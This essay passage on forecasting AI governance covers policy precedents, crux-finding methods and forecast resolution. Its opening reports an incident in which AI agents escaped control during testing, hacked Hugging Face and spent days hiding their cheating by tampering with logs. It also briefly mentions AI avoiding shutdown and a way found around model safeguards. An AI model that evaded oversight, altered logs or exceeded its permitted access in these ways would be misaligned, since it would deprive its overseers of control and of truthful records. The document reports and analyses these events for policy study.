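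Stan (2026) reports in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* that 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI in August to preserve its records. California sued on 16 November, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state says in its complaint that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory had identified.

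The state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and pay $2,500 for each one. It also wants a court order to change the company's practices, which could matter more than the money because a judge could impose binding safety requirements without waiting for Congress, though only on OpenAI. A public interest group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, has sued for a narrower order that would bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls that suit "completely without merit".

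Congress held hearings but passed no law. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) covers a hearing on 30 September at which Altman had declined to appear. Marius Hobbhahn told senators, "These are our warning shots." Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged them to consider strict liability, under which a developer would pay for certain kinds of serious harm even if nobody could prove intent or carelessness.

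Another proposal would let the Department of Homeland Security slow down or shut off a model during a loss of control. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, did not demand a new regulatory system even though his company had been the victim of an AI attack. He wanted companies to report attacks by AI agents publicly but did not endorse the Homeland Security bill, according to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*. By September he was arguing that existing cybersecurity laws were probably enough, Bolt (2026) reported in *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face’s CEO Says We Doesn’t Need*.

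The White House settled for its voluntary accord with the companies. Europe's AI Act already required OpenAI to report the attack, but Herbosch (2026) warns in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act may not cover future incidents. The United States and China agreed on their incident channel two months after the attack. The attack may have helped bring about that agreement, but officials also had other reasons to talk. Neither government limited what its developers could train.

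Some politicians cited the danger from China as a reason not to slow down. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," Senator Joni Ernst said at the hearing. Her colleague Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so severely, would let AI agents operate unchecked. That same month, Trump told reporters that "they want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot", as Condon reported.

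People also disagreed about what had happened. Eight days after the disclosure, the legal scholar Kate Klonick argued in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* (2026) that self-serving hype was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. The journalist Eoin Higgins wrote in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to restrict the agents properly, and that the agents had followed a logical path to an outside server. On that view, the attack resulted from bad security at one company and gave other companies little reason to slow down.

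This record is evidence against the view that one alarming incident would produce binding rules. It is much weaker evidence about how governments would respond to a disaster, because the attack met almost none of the conditions that Wilkinson and colleagues found in 2008. The victims were mainly American companies, commentators disputed the cause, no international AI regulator existed, and the president did not want emergency measures. Five months is also less time than any frontier AI law took to come into force.

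Suppose a forecaster is 50% sure that a major AI disaster would bring binding rules. An attack as small as this one might have had a 10% chance of producing such rules by December if that belief is true, and perhaps a 1% chance if it is false. Seeing no such rules should lower the forecaster's confidence only to about 48%.

The evidence on disclosure is more worrying for optimists, because a warning cannot change policy if nobody outside the company hears about it. If California is right, most of OpenAI's losses of control stayed secret for months. The agents may hide things too. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told the senators that the agents had spent days trying to conceal their cheating, partly by interfering with logs.

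### Four precedents for restraint

A forecaster can start by asking how often people have held back a technology before, rather than what an accident would do. The answer depends on the reference class, meaning the past cases the forecaster treats as comparable. Four cases come up often in debates about AI.

| Case | Actors | Value of the technology | Visibility of cheating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
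| Montreal Protocol (1987) | About two dozen governments at first, and a few large producers | Moderate, with substitutes on the way | High, since scientists can measure the gases in the air | Nearly complete phase-out |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Five recognized nuclear powers and nearly all other countries | Very high | Moderate | Nine nuclear-armed states today |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Most countries, led by the US, Britain and the Soviet Union | Low for states with nuclear weapons | Very low, with no inspections | The Soviet Union secretly broke it |
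| Asilomar meeting (1975) | About 150 people, mostly biologists | Uncertain, with no industry yet | Moderate, since researchers publish their work | A short moratorium, then safety rules |

The Montreal Protocol restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that destroy the ozone layer and were used in refrigerators and spray cans. Chemists warned of the danger in 1974. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the protocol two years later, before researchers had confirmed that CFCs caused the hole. DuPont, the largest producer, had come to support international limits, which would bind its competitors too. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

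Some producers cheated on the Montreal Protocol. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas had been rising since about 2012, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. Like CFCs, frontier AI has few large producers, and controls on chips could work like the protocol's trade restrictions. But a country that kept using CFCs gained only cheaper refrigerators, whereas one that kept developing AI might gain a decisive military advantage. AI also has no full substitute, although the specialized systems that Scher and colleagues would permit could provide some of its benefits.

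The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a better comparison because nuclear weapons, like AI, are valuable to states. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty was not the only cause, since American promises to defend allies also gave them less reason to build bombs. But inspectors missed a secret nuclear programme in Iraq until after the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

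However, the treaty mostly restrained countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons. The leading powers promised to negotiate disarmament, but the world's stockpile kept growing until 1986, when it reached about 70,000 warheads. The treaty is therefore a fairly strong precedent for the United States and China preventing other countries from building frontier AI, but a weak one for the two limiting themselves. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) quotes an expert who says slowing AI could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

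Governments valued biological weapons less when they agreed to give them up. President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, when the United States already had nuclear weapons and doubted that germs would be very useful militarily. The Biological Weapons Convention later banned the weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union, one of its three sponsors, responded by secretly expanding its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people.

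In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the military's role until 1992. By 1980 American officials suspected a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, but the accident did not lead to inspections. Later talks on adding inspections to the treaty collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft partly because inspectors might learn commercial and defence secrets.

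A ban on AI research would be open to the same kind of cheating. Large training runs are easier to find, so the comparison applies less well to a limit on big data centres.

Asilomar is the main precedent for self-regulation. In July 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers appear to have complied until February 1975, when scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions. The US government turned these precautions into rules for the research it funded, and relaxed them as the danger came to look smaller.

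Like those biologists, the AI employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* worry about their own research. But the biologists risked only delays to their papers, and most depended on public funders who could enforce the rules. AI developers have investors, and their rivals are a few months behind. When the Future of Life Institute asked them in 2023 for a pause about as long as the biologists', none agreed. The Asilomar rules also did not restrain the Soviet weapons programme, which was starting to use genetic engineering in the same years.

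### How the choice of cases sets the starting odds

Suppose a forecaster counts Montreal and Asilomar as successes, the Non-Proliferation Treaty as half a success, and the Biological Weapons Convention as a failure. A forecaster who counted only the first two cases would wrongly conclude that restraint always works. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction for small samples, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. With *s* successes in *n* cases, the estimated chance of success is (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2).

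| Cases counted | Successes | Starting estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal and Asilomar | 2 of 2 | 75% |
| The two weapons treaties | 0.5 of 2 | 38% |
| All four | 2.5 of 4 | 58% |
| All four, plus three failures to agree | 2.5 of 7 | 39% |

Two people who know the same history could therefore start with estimates almost 40 percentage points apart. Someone who sees AI as a hazardous product will think first of the treaty on CFCs, while someone who sees it as a weapon will think first of weapons treaties.

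The last row corrects a bias in the usual list, which contains only cases where people reached an agreement. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. In 1949 a committee of scientists advised the American government not to develop the hydrogen bomb, but President Truman went ahead and the Soviet Union soon followed. In 1972 the two countries limited their numbers of missile launchers but not the number of warheads each missile could carry, which then multiplied. The first three rows therefore help predict whether an agreement on AI would last once signed, but only the fourth helps predict whether rivals would sign one. Even 39% is probably too high an estimate of the chance that they would sign, because nobody has a complete list of the agreements that governments never tried to make.

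One omitted case, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, favours the optimists. It involved two rivals, as a US–China deal would, and limited a technology that both militaries wanted. American satellites spotted an illegal Soviet radar in 1983, the Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation, and the treaty lasted until the American withdrawal took effect in 2002. Adding it as a success to the other two weapons treaties raises the estimate for that group from 38% to 50%. One case can change the result this much because the samples are tiny, so a forecaster should treat any starting estimate as uncertain and adjust it for how AI differs.

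When comparing AI with past cases, the largest adjustments should probably be for how visible the technology is and how much each side values it. Missile defences needed large radars that satellites could photograph, and each side doubted that its own defences would stop a full attack. If inspectors can count chips but cannot see improvements in algorithms, cheating on an AI agreement would be harder to detect than cheating on missile defence and easier to detect than cheating on biological weapons.

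How much leaders value superintelligence depends on whether they think it can be controlled. If they think it would obey whoever built it first, they will value it more than any technology in these cases, and the starting estimate should fall a long way. If they come to think that nobody could control it, they would see it more as Nixon saw germ weapons, as dangerous to their owner and of little use in a war. An accident in which a government's own AI turned against it would be the most direct evidence that nobody could control the technology, so it might do more to bring about an agreement than a deadlier accident that people could blame on an enemy.

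## How a disagreement can be broken down into cruxes

A governance optimist and a governance pessimist can argue for hours about antitrust law, hidden data centres and Chernobyl without finding the belief that divides them. Several techniques exist for finding that belief. In 2023, researchers thoroughly tested one of them on a related question, whether AI will destroy humanity, and few participants changed their minds by much.

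### The double crux procedure

The Center for Applied Rationality developed double crux and taught it at workshops. CFAR sets it out in five steps, which two people arguing about AI governance could follow like this:

1. Find a disagreement. They may hold opposite views or only different probabilities, such as 60% and 90%.
2. Make it specific. "Will AI governance succeed?" could become "Will the United States and China agree to a binding limit on AI development by 2030?"
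3. Look for double cruxes. Each person writes down their own cruxes before hearing the other's, and then they compare lists.
4. Test the candidates. Each person imagines learning that the crux is true, then that it is false, and checks whether their view would really change.
5. Repeat the search on the crux itself, until it leads to something they can research or observe.

They might find, for example, that each would change position on a limit if they changed their mind about whether inspectors could detect secret training. Neither can look that up, so they search again and find a narrower question, such as whether intelligence agencies could spot a site with 1,000 advanced chips. CFAR counts finding a double crux as progress even before anyone settles it, because the two people now agree about what their conclusions depend on.

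Looking for cruxes works best when both people know the procedure and have agreed to use it. They have to accept that they might be wrong, assume good faith, believe that the question has a right answer and be curious about it. People in an ordinary argument have a reason to hide what their beliefs depend on, because an opponent would attack it. Corporate lobbyists and government negotiators have an especially strong reason to do so, so the procedure suits researchers and forecasters better than the people who make decisions.

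CFAR admits that its instructions are weakest on how to find cruxes. Some people's views rest on perhaps eight beliefs, any five of which would be enough to support the view, so no single belief is a crux. Many governance pessimists are probably in this position. Someone who doubts that companies will show restraint, that Congress will act quickly and that China wants a deal will not become an optimist on learning that verification works.

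It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from cruxes. A reader commenting on *Double Crux*, the version of CFAR's account posted on the forum LessWrong, suspected that the procedure helps mainly by giving people something to do other than try to win. Another critic asked for three public examples of real disagreements that it would resolve. In its account, CFAR asks readers for anecdotes but reports no experiment, so it answers neither of them.

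### An example with numbers

When people state their forecasts as probabilities, they can use a crux that would shift someone's view without reversing it. Suppose an optimist and a pessimist are forecasting whether there will be a binding US–China limit on AI development by 2030. Their crux is whether the two governments will agree by 2027 to a verification pilot in which inspectors from each country count the chips in one of the other's data centres.

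| | Optimist | Pessimist | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pilot | 50% | 10% | 40 |
| Chance of a limit if there is a pilot | 65% | 32% | 33 |
| Chance of a limit if there is no pilot | 15% | 2% | 13 |
| Overall chance of a limit | 40% | 5% | 35 |

The overall forecasts follow from the rows above them:

- Optimist: (0.5 × 65%) + (0.5 × 15%) = 40%
- Pessimist: (0.1 × 32%) + (0.9 × 2%) = 5%

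By the end of 2027 they will know whether the governments agreed to a pilot. The gap between them will then be 33 points if the governments agreed and 13 if not. The average of their two estimates for the pilot is 30%, so the expected gap is (0.3 × 33) + (0.7 × 13) = 19 points. Learning this should therefore narrow their current 35-point gap by 16 points on average, a little under half.

Nearly all of that comes from the case with no pilot. A pilot would make the optimist 25 points more hopeful and the pessimist 27, leaving them almost as far apart as before. Without a pilot, the optimist would become 25 points less hopeful, while the pessimist, who expected this, would become only three points less hopeful.

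To find out where the disagreement lies, they can exchange one number at a time and recalculate.

| Number exchanged | Pessimist's forecast with the optimist's number | Optimist's forecast with the pessimist's number |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pilot | 17% (up 12 points) | 20% (down 20) |
| Chance of a limit after a pilot | 8.3% (up 3.3) | 23.5% (down 16.5) |
| Chance of a limit without a pilot | 16.7% (up 11.7) | 33.5% (down 6.5) |

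The chance of a pilot matters most to both the optimist and the pessimist. The optimist would gain little by arguing that a successful pilot leads to a treaty, because the pessimist thinks a pilot is so unlikely that fully accepting this point would raise the pessimist's estimate by only 3.3 points. A convincing argument that a limit could come about without a pilot would raise it much more. The pessimist, however, could greatly lower the optimist's estimate by showing that pilots seldom lead to treaties.

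Averaging the two changes in each row gives 16, 9.9 and 9.1 points, which add up to the gap of 35. News about the pilot can settle the 16 points. The other 19 come from different beliefs about what would happen next, and the two people need further cruxes for those.

### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

The Forecasting Research Institute tried a similar approach with real forecasters in an adversarial collaboration, a study that people who disagree design together to explain or settle their disagreement. It examined the risk of catastrophe from AI, not the chance that governance would succeed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the full account, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a later version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in 2025.

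The study grew out of a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and neither group persuaded the other. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments before, and that they had too little time to absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions.

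So the institute gave 22 people eight weeks, in April and May 2023, to discuss only AI. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers whom the institute expected to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. "Catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse of civilization lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

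Participants debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other camp, in which they summarized each other's views and then proposed cruxes. Participants and the institute's staff came up with about 250 ideas, nearly all for events that might happen by 2030. The staff turned the best into 33 questions that took participants about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened.

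Rosenberg and colleagues rated the questions in two ways. The value of information is how much one person expects to learn from the answer. It uses logarithmic scoring, in which a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. If the answer moves a forecast from *p* to *r*, and *r* is the better estimate, the expected gain in score is:

*r* log(*r* ÷ *p*) + (1 − *r*) log((1 − *r*) ÷ (1 − *p*))

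The value of information is the average of this gain over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is. Rosenberg and colleagues compare it with the gain from a crystal ball that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. In the invented example, news about the pilot has about 20% of the crystal ball's value for the optimist and 24% for the pessimist.

The value of discrimination is how much closer the answer to a question should bring two people, like the fall from 35 points to 19. It is negative if the answer should drive them further apart. Rosenberg and colleagues measure this on a logarithmic scale too, so a move from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for more than one from 15% to 18%. They also combine the two people's estimates of the event using the geometric mean of their odds. For estimates of 50% and 10%, the odds are 1 and 1/9 and their geometric mean is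 1/3, which gives a combined chance of 25%, compared with 30% from a simple average.

### What the study found

The concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The best crux was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. It was the strongest crux for 49 of the 121 pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant.

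Even so, it would not bring them much closer. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with two participants whom they call Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an evaluator finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% |
| Risk of catastrophe if so | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Risk of catastrophe if not | 0.196% | 19.4% |
| Overall risk of catastrophe | 0.2% | 22.9% |

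The gap between them would widen from 22.7 points to about 30 if an evaluator found the abilities, and narrow to about 19 if none did. On average it would shrink by roughly one point, or about 5%. As with the pilot, most of the agreement would come from evaluators not finding the abilities, which would reassure the more worried person.

The pilot in the invented example closes nearly half the gap, which shows how easily made-up numbers can make a crux look more important than it would be in practice. Each participant's own best question was typically only 5–10% as informative as knowing the outcome for certain. For people looking for cruxes about governance, finding one that closes a tenth of their disagreement would be a good result.

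The participants also forecast several governance events. The table gives each group's median forecast of the chance that each event would happen by 2030, and the concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe if it did and if it did not.

| Event | Concerned | Sceptics | Concerned group's risk if it happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced international pause of at least six months | 5% | 3% | 9% | 22% |
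| International AI safety body that includes the US and China | 25% | 15% | 17% | 22% |
| US law or rule requiring tests before deployment | 80% | 10% | 21% | 21% |
| At least four of 12 proposed US policies in force | 65% | 15% | 20% | 23% |

None of these events would noticeably change the median sceptic's estimate of 0.1%. A pause would more than halve the concerned group's estimate, but both groups thought one unlikely. Without a pause, the concerned group would become slightly more worried, so resolving the question should push the groups slightly further apart. The groups disagreed most about compulsory testing, yet the typical person in each thought it would not change their estimate of the risk of catastrophe. A question can therefore be a good crux for AI risk but a poor one for governance, or vice versa.

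The ten-minute answers were also unstable. When participants spent about an hour on a stricter question, whether the United States would adopt at least five of the 12 policies, the concerned group's median was 36% and the sceptics' was 50%. The sceptics' median had more than tripled, even though this result is harder to achieve, and it was now higher than the concerned group's instead of lower. The second question may have allowed up to a year longer, but that can hardly explain so large a change.

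An event can also seem unlikely to both sides without being a crux for either. One of the 33 questions was whether AI would be responsible for solving one of a list of famous mathematical problems by 2030. The concerned group put the probability at 10% and the sceptics at 20%, but both groups said that such a solution would hardly change their view of the risk.

### Why the disagreement persisted

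Misunderstanding probably explains little of the disagreement. In a survey at the end, each group could state the other's best arguments much as the other group did. But some participants still thought the other side had misunderstood them, and people can summarize a view without seeing why someone finds it convincing.

This is partly because a person who puts a risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%. The average of their possible future estimates has to equal today's, so the sceptics could not expect any question to change their estimates much. The deadline of 2100 also left 70 years in which things could change after the last crux was settled.

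The two camps also expected similar events at very different times. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at over 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, with the median sceptic giving a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics expected this in 2450. The groups gave similar odds, 40% for the concerned and 30% for the sceptics, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad within the next thousand years.

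These forecasts reflected a disagreement about what counts as evidence. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group doubted that past cases were much of a guide to something as new as AI. The sceptics thought it extraordinary to claim that AI would wipe out a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it extraordinary to claim that people would go on living safely beside something cleverer than themselves.

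The two camps also trusted different people. Of the questions that would resolve by 2030, the most informative for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried, while for the concerned group it was whether well-known alignment researchers would become less worried. The median sceptic would not change their forecast if those researchers halved their estimates, so this question should widen the gap between the camps more than any other.

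*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains Robert Aumann's theorem that perfectly rational people cannot disagree about how probable a claim is if they start from the same prior beliefs and their probability estimates and rationality are common knowledge among them. Real people start from different priors and distrust one another's reasoning, so they can exchange every argument they have and still disagree.

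Participants changed their forecasts mostly because of news. Six concerned participants lowered theirs, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Yet concerned participants had often said that particular AI policies would hardly change their estimates. They may have been poor judges of what would change their minds, or they may have learned more from a general shift in attitudes than they would have from any single policy. Either way, forecasters should not rely too heavily on people's own lists of cruxes.

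Scholars in other fields report more changes of belief than the AI forecasters did. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed people who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% of responses described someone changing their beliefs, 24% described no change and 41% described the outcome as complicated. Many of these scholars ran new studies together, whereas the AI forecasters could only discuss existing evidence about a distant event.

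### Who took part

The small sample limits these findings. When Rosenberg and colleagues resampled their data to see how much depended on which 11 people happened to be in each camp, only a few questions kept their places in the rankings. People within each camp also disagreed with one another, so the two camps' medians may hide several different views of AI.

The institute chose participants who disagreed strongly, so we can learn little from the study about people in the middle, who may be easier to persuade. It found the concerned participants through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and through the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common. This addressed complaints that the earlier tournament had lacked experts who could make the case for AI risk. But the concerned group therefore came largely from one social network, which may be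 why its members trusted the same researchers. Most of the sceptics were generalists, so they did not represent AI researchers who doubt the danger.

The choice of question may also have exaggerated the gap. Someone who thinks AI is likely to take control from humans but unlikely to kill them all would seem less worried than they are. The camps were somewhat closer on whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, giving probabilities of 32% and 1%.

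### What carries over to AI governance

There are two reasons to expect cruxes to work better for governance. Many governance forecasts end in 2030 or 2035, so forecasters can learn about a large part of the remaining time from an event in 2027. Most of the forecasts also lie between about 5% and 40%, so both sides have room to revise their forecasts.

The same problem of trust probably arises here. An optimist may be persuaded by diplomats who report progress, while a pessimist waits to hear from engineers who have inspected a data centre. If they choose "experts say verification is ready" as their crux, they are likely to argue afterwards about which experts count. They can avoid this by choosing an observable event, such as inspectors entering a particular building.

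People can also imagine different events when they read the same words. Rosenberg and colleagues note that a worried person reading a question about an AI resisting shutdown may imagine it defying a government, while a sceptic imagines a technicality. Similarly, an optimist who hears "verification pilot" may picture inspectors with wide access, while a pessimist pictures a photo opportunity. Part of the 33-point gap after a pilot could disappear once the two describe the pilot in detail.

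*All forecasting is conditional forecasting* raises a deeper objection. Asking both sides the same conditional questions assumes that they think in terms of the same events, and often they don't. A pessimist who thinks treaties depend on which faction is winning in Beijing may have little to say about pilots. The essay suggests that each person could instead put their own probabilities into the other's model to find out whether they disagree about the probabilities or about which events matter.

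### Conditional trees and measurable indicators

A single crux usually leaves most of a disagreement unexplained, so forecasters can link several together. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to draw simplified Bayesian networks. In these diagrams, the probability of each event depends on the events before it. According to Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), the project involved 21 AI experts and the ultimate question was whether AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100.

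Eight superforecasters then judged how informative each question would be about the risk of extinction. They rated the tree questions that would resolve in 2030 as, on average, nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Eight people are too few for a precise figure, but the result suggests that the answers to the most popular questions often would not change forecasters' minds.

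A tree can also provide an earlier answer. Suppose the optimist and the pessimist agree that a pilot is 82% likely if the two governments begin formal talks on verification by the middle of 2027, and 2% likely if they do not. They differ only on whether the talks will begin, which the optimist thinks 60% likely and the pessimist 10%. These numbers reproduce their forecasts of 50% and 10% for the pilot:

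- Optimist: (0.6 × 82%) + (0.4 × 2%) = 50%
- Pessimist: (0.1 × 82%) + (0.9 × 2%) = 10%

If the talks matter only because they make a pilot more likely, their forecasts of a binding limit become 56% and 27% if talks begin, and 16% and 3% if they do not. The expected gap is again about 19 points, so learning whether talks begin would reduce their disagreement about as much as learning whether the pilot happens, and up to six months sooner.

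Trees become unwieldy when many small developments matter and none is decisive. Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, have proposed splitting a broad scenario into the forces that would bring it about, then choosing measurable indicators for each force. For a US–China limit, one force might be trust between the governments. Its indicators could include how often officials meet about AI, whether either side has used the incident channel, and how many advanced chips Washington lets China buy. Two forecasters would still have to say beforehand how they would interpret each indicator, since more chip sales could show growing trust or only successful lobbying.

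CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* warns that some disagreements about probabilities are about how to express ignorance. In its example, you know that at least one side of a die has a star and that as many as four might. You could reasonably put the chance of rolling a star at 1/6, counting only the side you know about, or at 4/6, counting every side that might have one. CSET suggests stating both figures, which it calls belief and plausibility. A pessimist's 5% for a US–China limit may be closer to a belief figure, and an optimist's 40% closer to a plausibility figure. If so, they could agree about all the evidence and would only need to say which figure they mean.

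### When there is no near-term crux

People with opposite views of the future sometimes expect much the same for the next few years. At a two-day CSET workshop in July 2025, one author from the "AI 2027" scenario and one from "AI as Normal Technology" looked for strong disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. Later that year, three of the scenario's authors, including Kokotajlo and Lifland, joined Kapoor and Narayanan in listing 11 points of agreement in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

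On governance, all five wanted frontier developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to check developers' systems, and whistleblowers to have stronger protection. They also wanted governments to build up their own expertise and watch for any company secretly using AI to improve AI very fast. People can therefore agree on what the law should require now without first settling how powerful AI will become. The statement did not cover a pause or a treaty with China, and the case for either depends much more on that question.

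Agreement about the near future made it harder to find out who was right about the long run. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that it is hard to understand one worldview while committed to another, and they explain why they see little middle ground between the two. But the group kept working together to find measurements that could tell their two futures apart early.

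Some of the common ground has since disappeared. In the statement, all five thought that AI able to do virtually everything as well as top humans would probably not arrive before 2029. By November 2026, the AI Futures Project thought there was about an even chance of such AI arriving before 2028, while Kapoor and Narayanan still expected human and organizational change to set the pace. The two sides now disagree about whether AI will take over AI research in 2027, which gives them the near-term crux they could not find in 2025.

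## How forecasts about governance can be tested

A near-term crux can settle a disagreement only if both people later agree about what happened. Before anyone gives a probability, forecasters therefore set a deadline, a source that will report the outcome, and resolution criteria, which are the written rules for deciding whether the event has happened. The question "Will AI governance improve?" has none of these, so an optimist and a pessimist could both conclude in 2030 that they had been right.

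A forecast also needs a probability to be testable. *Three Possible 2025 Worlds that Should Inform Policy Today* (Aiken and Page, 2020) described three futures, each with measurable warning signs such as trade levels and visa numbers. One of them, with high tension between the United States and China and a booming AI industry, is close to what happened. But Aiken and Page did not say how likely they thought each future was.

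### The directive that did not count

The LEAP panel's question about government restrictions on AI shows how much the wording matters. On 12 June 2026, a US order suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count the order, though many people would say it was what the panel had forecast. The question was about a model's initial public release, and Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. If the order had come a day before the launch, the question might well have resolved yes, although the danger from the models would have been the same.

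A second borderline case came two weeks later, when OpenAI began the launch of GPT-5.6 with a limited preview for a small group of partners. It said it did this at the US government's request. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that the government had lifted the restrictions. This time the limit came before general release, but officials had requested it, not ordered it. People who think a company cannot refuse such a request would say that the government restricted the release, while those who read "restrict" strictly would say that OpenAI restricted itself.

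People could also dispute whether the restriction was imposed on safety grounds, as the panel's question required. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the government's letter to Anthropic invoked its powers over technologies essential to national security and over exports that might help foreign military intelligence. Yet officials reportedly acted because researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards.

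The same letter, which came too late for the previous question, also seems too narrow for one that the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public forecasting project, had opened seven months earlier. That question, *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* (2025), required controls that "apply broadly" and do not target a single company.

The choice of source can also make a forecast hard to resolve. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government had not published the order, so the public first learned of it from Anthropic. A forecasting question that accepts only official publications could miss a secret order, while one that accepts a company's word depends on the company choosing to speak and being honest.

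Question writers can reduce these problems by asking several similar questions, such as whether a government will order a restriction before release, request one before release, or order one afterwards. They can also state what they are trying to find out. Manifold's *Will more US AI models be subject to US export control directives*, written after the order, says its basic question is whether "something like this" will happen again in 2026 and then gives detailed rules. Traders put the chance at 52%.

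Another option is to let a judge decide unforeseen cases. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation* allows staff to consider the "spirit" of the question. This makes absurd results less likely, but forecasters then have to predict the judge's decision as well as what Congress will do.

Some forecasting questions can't be resolved fairly. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) asked whether the government would find before 2026 that someone had used at least 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Forecasters gave this a 90% chance, but Metaculus annulled the question. President Biden's 2023 executive order had required developers to report such models, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, probably leaving no official responsible for deciding.

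Compound forecasts cause a different difficulty, because one part can be resolved before the other. State of AI's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* reviews a prediction that Trump would issue an order to ban state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. Trump issued an order against state laws within two months, but the prediction about the Supreme Court remained open. If the forecasters had made two separate predictions, they could have received credit for the first.

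### What one outcome can show

The Brier score is a common measure of a forecast's accuracy. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose an optimist gives a 40% chance of a binding US–China limit on AI development by 2030, and a pessimist gives 5%.

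| Outcome | Optimist's score | Pessimist's score | How far the outcome favours one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.16 | 0.0025 | Pessimist, by 1.6 to 1 |
| A limit | 0.36 | 0.9025 | Optimist, by 8 to 1 |

The last column compares the probabilities that the two people gave to the actual outcome. The pessimist gave "no limit" a 95% chance and the optimist gave it 60%, a ratio of about 1.6 (95 ÷ 60). An observer who had trusted them equally should now be about 61% confident that the pessimist's forecast was better. With a limit, the observer would instead be 89% confident that the optimist's was better.

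The Brier scores alone could mislead people here. If there is no limit, the evidence against the optimist is weak, because the optimist also thought "no limit" was the more likely outcome. But the optimist's score would still be 64 times the pessimist's, and a higher score is worse.

Over many questions the Brier score is fairer. If the true chance of an event is *q*, someone who forecasts *p* can expect a score of:

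*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

Nobody can avoid the first part, which comes from chance. The second part is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so forecasters do best on average by giving their honest probability. But if the true chance is 40%, the pessimist will still beat the optimist on a single question 60% of the time. Over 20 independent questions like this one, whichever of them was right would have the better total score at least 94% of the time.

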